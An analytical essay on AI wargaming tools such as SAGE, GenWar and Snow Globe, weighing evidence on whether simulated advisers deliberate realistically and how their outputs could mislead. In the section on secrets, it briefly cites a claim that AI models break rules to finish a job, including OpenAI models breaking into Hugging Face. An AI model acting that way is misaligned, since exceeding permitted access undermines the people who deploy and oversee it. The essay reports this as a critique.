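Organisations that work for the US government have built wargaming tools with simulated advisers. Two examples are SAGE, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and Snow Globe, from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Most public information about these tools comes from their developers, who explain what the tools do but offer little evidence on how well the advisers deliberate.

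### SAGE

In its simplest form, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, or SAGE, simulates a National Security Council meeting at which policymakers debate a course of action. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*, chatbots can play some or all of the policymakers. They can also play the staff who advise a human player, the agencies that carry out orders, foreign governments, the adversary's leaders, and the arbiter who decides what happens when the two sides' plans conflict.

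An official could therefore chair the Varnia committee with five simulated colleagues, send the destroyer, and learn an hour later how Varnia responded and how the crisis ended. But if one model plays all these parts, its biases affect the advice, the enemy's response and the judgment of both.

SAGE entered beta testing in August 2025, with former senior Pentagon officials among the testers. James Miller, a former undersecretary of defense who oversees policy and analysis at APL, said SAGE "loves to go off the rails" when chatbots play every role, but he thought even the wilder outcomes could give a person something to think about. Andrew Mara, who heads national security analysis at APL, said the aim was to explore more alternatives than people could and point them to patterns and outliers that deserve attention, rather than to find "the answer."

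APL also has a tool called GenWar, which lets users describe a battle in plain English. A chatbot translates the description into inputs for AFSIM, a military simulation that can otherwise take specialists a month or more to set up. The chatbot can make things up, but AFSIM rejects physically impossible moves, such as landing sixteen aircraft on the moon. SAGE's meetings have no comparable safeguard, so a simulated Deputy Secretary of State could agree to a plan that the real one would resign over.

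In October 2025, Johns Hopkins APL announced GenWar Lab, which brings this work together. Its tabletop exercise tool, GenWar TTX, lets commanders and civilian leaders question AI agents modelled on senior decision-makers, adversary leaders and advisory staff. GenWar TTX is probably SAGE under a new name, since the descriptions match closely, though the announcement does not mention SAGE. APL expected to open a dedicated facility for the lab in 2026. Parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had also asked for versions of the lab's tools that run on classified networks.

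Neither account explains how the simulated officials take turns, whether each can hold private information, or how they reach a decision. Neither compares a simulated meeting with a real one.

### Snow Globe

Snow Globe is open-source software, so much more is known about its design. Hogan and Brennen built it from three kinds of agents. A player receives the history of the game and a persona, and answers a question such as "What action or actions do you take in response?" A team collects its members' separate answers, and a designated leader combines them into one. The control agent moderates the game and describes what happens next.

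The designer can give each player a different, incomplete history, so players can hold private information. Teams can also contain other teams, so a simulated State Department could settle its position internally before its deputy secretary joins the committee.

In the Varnia crisis, the Deputy Secretary of State's answer might mention the foreign minister's offer to release the crew. The leader would read it, but the vice chairman would not, and so could not respond by withdrawing the proposal for a raid. This design protects the members from pressure to conform because they don't see each other's answers, but it also prevents them from persuading each other. Any disagreement reaches the leader intact, but the leader can ignore it or, like some of the simulated chairs at Stanford, add everyone's suggestions together.

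The control agent has instructions to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the following month or year. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce riots, defections and other events that no player had ordered. When the narrative went wrong, it was often because the control agent had invented plans for the players. To tell whether a committee's advice caused a war, a researcher therefore has to check that the control agent did not introduce the war itself.

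### The April 2025 game

In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation used Snow Globe to learn how intelligence officers might work with AI, not to simulate a committee. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis between countries with invented names. The players talked to each other and to AI assistants running on GPT-4o.

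Before the game, the players chose their assistants from six personas. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician focused on immediate problems and the Strategist on long-term outcomes. The Detail Oriented persona wrote specific plans, while the Big Picture persona emphasised overall goals.

Brennan and colleagues report that the personas gave distinctive advice. When asked for military options, the Aggressor gave a detailed list of aggressive strategies, although almost any assistant might have answered that question the same way. The Tactician's answer to a question about Ukraine is a better example. It covered both the short and the long term but steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role without being prompted to.

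In a survey after the game, the players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and three-quarters said that it had helped them or their team achieve their goals. There were six players, and three-quarters is a whole number of people only if four of them answered, so each figure probably represents three people. Brennan and colleagues do not describe the new options or say whether the players adopted them.

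The players often consulted the assistants and were generally receptive to their recommendations, but long answers seemed to put them off. Only one player, who had much more experience with prompting than the others, asked an assistant to show its sources and reasoning. An assistant's objection is of little use if players don't read far enough to see it or never ask what it is based on.

Letting players choose their advisers also has a disadvantage, because someone who picks the Aggressor has already decided what sort of advice to hear. Alexander George's multiple advocacy would require somebody to make sure that the player also hears from the Pacifist.

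An earlier play-test had gone less well. In-Q-Tel had asked participants what they wanted from an assistant and built a personalised one for each of them, using Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on local hardware. The assistants behaved surprisingly alike. Brennan and colleagues thought they could improve both their questionnaire and the way they had implemented the personas. They also wondered whether people could know what they wanted before seeing what the tool could do.

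The model may have contributed to the improvement. In other tests, Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted the persona, and GPT-3.5 did so less. But In-Q-Tel changed both the model and the personas before the April game, so the improvement could have come from either change. The new personas had deliberately contrasting temperaments instead of preferences gathered from a questionnaire.

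### Distinct advice and the team's choice

In the Stanford study, making every player a pacifist or a sociopath had no significant effect on the team's actions. That result is compatible with these distinctive assistants because the two studies measured different things.

| Test | Personas | What the researchers looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow Globe play-test | Based on each user's stated preferences | Advice to a person | Assistants behaved alike |
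| April 2025 game | Six contrasting temperaments | Advice to a person | Distinctive advice |
| Snow Globe border crisis | "Hawk" or "dove" leaders | Whether armed conflict broke out | More conflict with more hawks |
| Stanford experiment | Teams made up entirely of pacifists or sociopaths | The team's orders | No significant difference |

An assistant can sound like a pacifist throughout a conversation without changing what anyone does. Suppose the player chairing the Varnia committee consults the Pacifist, who recommends accepting the foreign minister's offer, and the Aggressor, who recommends a raid that night. The player makes the decision, and might send the destroyer whatever they say. At Stanford, the same model wrote the advisers' lines and filled in the form, so a persona could affect the result only by changing the model's own choice. *ANIMASK* found a similar difference between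 how fictional characters sounded and how they acted.

Personas did affect the outcome of the border crisis in the table, which makes it harder to reconcile with Stanford's result. Hogan and Brennen had two simulated leaders compete for a province that had declared independence. Doves were meant to avoid war no matter what, and hawks to hold or win the province even if that meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 is too large for that. Hogan and Brennen also contrast their result with Stanford's.

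One likely reason for the difference is that these personas included goals. A hawk's prompt explicitly permitted war, whereas "aggressive sociopath" describes a temperament, and the Stanford players also had an official's job and a president's priorities to follow. League and Dawson's simulated Red state likewise used nuclear weapons only once it had an explicit objective. Hogan and Brennen's leaders also decided alone, without colleagues to moderate their views. Anyone who wants a simulated adviser to keep its position in a committee should probably specify what the adviser is trying to protect, not just whether it is bold or cautious. The games probably ran on the small Mistral model that Hogan and Brennen recommend, so the frequencies are weak evidence about current systems.

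### Cheap games and the butcher's thumb

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* makes the most ambitious case for simulated players. Its authors are Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Dan Tadross, who managed federal work at the AI company Scale AI and so had a commercial interest. They say a typical analytical wargame costs the US government hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The best players are often too busy to take part, and Chinese or Russian players are even harder to recruit.

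Jensen, Atalan and Tadross propose training models on data about the people or institutions they are to represent. Military students could then plan with a simulated ally and fight a simulated enemy as often as they liked. Designers could also vary the opening scenario. The three complain that research teams tend to choose the most frightening version of the enemy, so that the game always leads to war. For the price of one traditional game, a team could try several starting points and see which of the players' choices depend on the starting point.

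To support the use of simulated players, they cite evidence that synthetic data can reproduce the response patterns of different groups of people. This does not show that agents can conduct a meeting. In the *DEBATE* replays, agents started with real people's opinions and then converged much more than those people had.

Repetition does not solve this problem. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise figure that is still a few ounces too high.

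Suppose real deputies would send the destroyer in 30 percent of crises like Varnia's, and a simulated committee sends it in 60 percent. After 20 games, the researcher's estimate has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. After 2,000 games, the margin is about 2 points, but the estimate is still about 30 points too high. The hundreds of games that APL hopes to run within days would reveal recurring patterns, but some of them would come from the simulation's bias.

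League and Dawson still favour running many games. A researcher cannot control how well human players slept or what their careers have taught them, but can change one fact in a model's prompt and keep everything else the same. Comparing models from different companies can also reveal biases that researchers might miss with only one model. It would not reveal biases that all the models share, so League and Dawson also want to calibrate the models against external benchmarks such as human play, historical cases, or games with a calculable best strategy.

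Matching history is an unreliable test, however. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was repeating the history it had learned. A simulated ExComm that recommends a blockade of Cuba might be doing the same, in which case its resemblance to Kennedy's advisers would be no reason to trust it with a new crisis.

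### What a game without people measures

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to the idea of replacing human players with models. They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so games played only by models provide data about models. They consider it a category error to treat such games as a search for the best strategy. Because they want to know why people made their choices, they see the discussion after a game as essential. A researcher can also question a model afterwards, but experiments on post-hoc reasoning give little reason to trust its explanation.

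Their argument about training data is especially relevant to simulated committees. States publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. In private, officials often discuss how credible those threats are, and these conversations are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A model has presumably learned how a Deputies Committee talks from memoirs, declassified records and fiction. It may therefore reproduce the official position much better than officials' private doubts, which would be the source of much of the dissent.

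Jonathan Compton, Joseph Mroszczyk and Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College go further in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), writing that the power of a wargame lies in the dialogue within each team, which "can't be automated". Most of their article concerns computer models that decide who wins a battle. They worry that players who would argue with a human umpire will accept a computer's result without question, and that commanders will learn to beat the model rather than the enemy. Simulated advisers could also teach the wrong lesson, since a trainee who chairs ten agreeable simulated committees may learn to expect no objections, and then fail to ask a real committee for its doubts.

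League and Dawson, writing partly in reply to Panda and Reddie, concede that games between models reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war. But they think models are worth studying in their own right, because future decisions may come from teams of people and AI systems. They would define wargaming as the study of "decision-maker cognition", human or not. If a government relies on a model for advice, watching that model advise in a simulated crisis directly tests part of the government's decision-making.

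This is a good defence of the April 2025 game, in which people actually worked with AI assistants. It would also cover a test of whether GPT-4o recommends a raid when an official asks it about Varnia. It doesn't cover a game in which GPT-4o plays the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the researcher draws conclusions about vice chairmen, because the researcher still needs evidence that the model resembles the person it plays.

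Panda and Reddie are happy for models to write scenarios, anticipate players' requests for information, help a human team think through an adversary's likely responses, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons did not match their decisions. League and Dawson, on the other side of the exchange, accept all of these uses. Compton and colleagues also support using AI to analyse notes, surveys and debriefs after a game.

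### Grudges, secrets and forgetfulness

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even much better language models will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional does. In a matrix game, players give reasons why an action would or would not succeed, and the moderator uses those reasons to decide the result.

Cohen mainly argues that people are too strange to imitate. They arrive with a grudge against the facilitator or a fondness for another player. They forget things, and nobody has established what they forget, how much, or how accurately they remember the rest. A language model knows far more than even the best-informed specialist, which Cohen considers a disadvantage for the model. People also weigh their own interests against a general need for stability and survival, while a model optimizes for the best answer to its assigned task.

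Cohen also asks whether a model would keep a secret. Professional games often follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and organisers have to remind even human players of this. Cohen sees no reason to expect better from a machine that will break rules to finish a job, and cites OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

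Some of these traits are easy to add to a simulation. A prompt can state that the Deputy Secretary of Defense has resented the Deputy Secretary of State since a budget dispute last spring. Snow Globe can withhold part of the game's history from a player, which is a crude form of forgetting. A designer can also keep a secret from an agent. But if nobody knows the pattern of human forgetting, the designer has to guess which facts to remove, and the simulated forgetting will probably be more orderly than a tired official's.

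League and Dawson reply more generally that AI players should be compared with human players, not with perfection. The people who play deputies in a wargame are not the real deputies either. A retired officer's grudge against the facilitator makes the game more human, but it does not show how the current vice chairman would behave. In a study of how committees usually decide, such quirks may even be noise.

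That reply is less convincing when one person's temperament could decide the outcome. Specialists who reviewed the simulated Russia in Wolfe's Arctic game found that temperament was missing. They described a Russian leadership that fears humiliation, reads hostility into well-meant Western actions, and sometimes treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken. The model instead proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed to serve no particular Russian purpose. Some participants also found it hard to respond realistically because they could not interpret the opponent's intentions.

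The model was still useful to the people playing against it. It invented a legal claim to the disputed waters, so the allies had to debate how to answer a baseless argument that sounded plausible. Posing a good problem doesn't require an opponent to represent anyone accurately. It is a much lower standard than the one Cohen has in mind, and current models can sometimes meet it.

### One voice in six seats

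A simulated committee can also mislead readers into counting its six advisers as six separate opinions, because the advisers have titles, take turns and reach a recommendation. If their roles collapse into one, as the assistants' personalities did in the Snow Globe play-test, the recommendation reflects roughly one opinion. The hospital simulation in which different roles' ratings grew alike shows that discussion can cause this even when the roles start out distinct.

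The appearance of deliberation then makes it possible, even without fraud, to pass off one person's choice, or one model's, as the considered judgement of a group. Suppose the simulated Varnia committee recommends a raid in 20 percent of its meetings. An official who favours the raid runs the simulation ten times, adjusting small details between some runs, and keeps the most persuasive transcript. Even if the adjustments have no effect, the chance of at least one recommendation to raid is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The transcript will show six advisers, several considerations on each side and a sober conclusion, with no record of the other nine meetings.

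Officials can also use a real committee to justify a decision they have already made, but its members can complain, testify to Congress or write memoirs. Simulated members can't be held responsible, so responsibility has to rest with the people who build the tool, run it and use the result.

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, and they worry more about its influence than its incompetence. They call for more research on whether language models are safe and whether people can understand and explain their outputs, because military organisations have begun using the models to explore the consequences of real decisions.

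One response to that concern would be to require a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a tool is safe enough for a particular use. For a simulated committee, an auditor would need the exact version of the model, every prompt, every run including the discarded ones, and each adviser's private answer before the discussion. CSIS already recommends that designers of AI-supported games list their prompts and label their data so that others can repeat the work.

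An auditor can use such records to verify that the official ran ten meetings, but would also have to test whether the advisers' arguments affected the recommendation. Developers could reasonably reply that all this is excessive for software that suggests ideas to students. That objection is a strong reason to tie the safety case to the intended use, since the same tool might be acceptable for a classroom exercise but not for advising the President.

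Companies also update their models, sometimes in the middle of a study, and an auditor cannot repeat a test on a model that no longer exists. League and Dawson therefore suggest storing models locally, which would also help with classified scenarios. However, the stored models may be older than the ones officials use.

### Uses that need realistic dissent

Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, two political scientists at RAND, sort uses of AI in wargames by whether researchers can check the results. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), they consider AI fairly safe for familiar topics, whether it runs variations of an established game or helps to design a new one, because researchers can compare the output with other evidence. They see more risk when the topic is poorly understood, and the most when the game is also new. They consider AI more useful for analysing what players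 did than for explaining why. They also warn that replacing people with AI may teach researchers more about human-machine interaction than about the problem being studied.

For simulated advisers, it also helps to ask what would go wrong if the advisers agreed too readily.

| Use | Dependence on realistic dissent | What happens if the advisers agree too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios and analysing notes | None | Nothing, because no committee is needed |
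| Testing a model that officials may consult | None | The test has found something worth knowing about the model |
| Suggesting options to human players | Low | The list of options may be short or repetitive |
| Playing an opponent | Low to moderate | The opponent may be too orderly and too predictable |
| Training someone to chair a committee | High | The trainee gets no practice in drawing out and settling objections |
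| Estimating what a human committee would decide | Very high | The estimate may be wrong, and more runs will not correct it |
| Supporting a recommendation in a real crisis | Very high | One opinion may pass for a consensus |

Suggesting options is the use with the most direct evidence of value to players, though the evidence is thin. It comes from probably three people in the April game and from the deputies at George Mason, who said they would have considered ideas that only GPT-4 had proposed. If an assistant points out that a neutral country's coast guard could escort the cable-repair ship home, the player can judge the idea on its merits, whether or not a real Deputy Secretary of State would have suggested it. For this purpose, the personas should be as different as possible, even if that makes them caricatures.

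Training needs more realism, but not necessarily an accurate forecast. An instructor could script an adviser to object at an awkward moment, much as flight simulators present engine failures more often than they occur in real flights. The trainee would get useful practice handling dissent but learn nothing reliable about how often it occurs. The instructor would have to explain this, or the trainee might expect conflict in every meeting.

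The categories are easy to mix up in practice because one tool can serve them all. Miller recommends wargaming both for planning budgets years ahead and for thinking up the next move during a crisis. An analyst might run the Varnia committee 300 times to collect ideas and find that it chose the destroyer in 210 of the games. The ideas can go straight to the deputies for discussion. But the analyst should leave the 70 percent figure out of the briefing unless there is evidence that simulated and human committees choose alike. Without that evidence, someone will read the figure as the odds that experienced officials would choose the destroyer.
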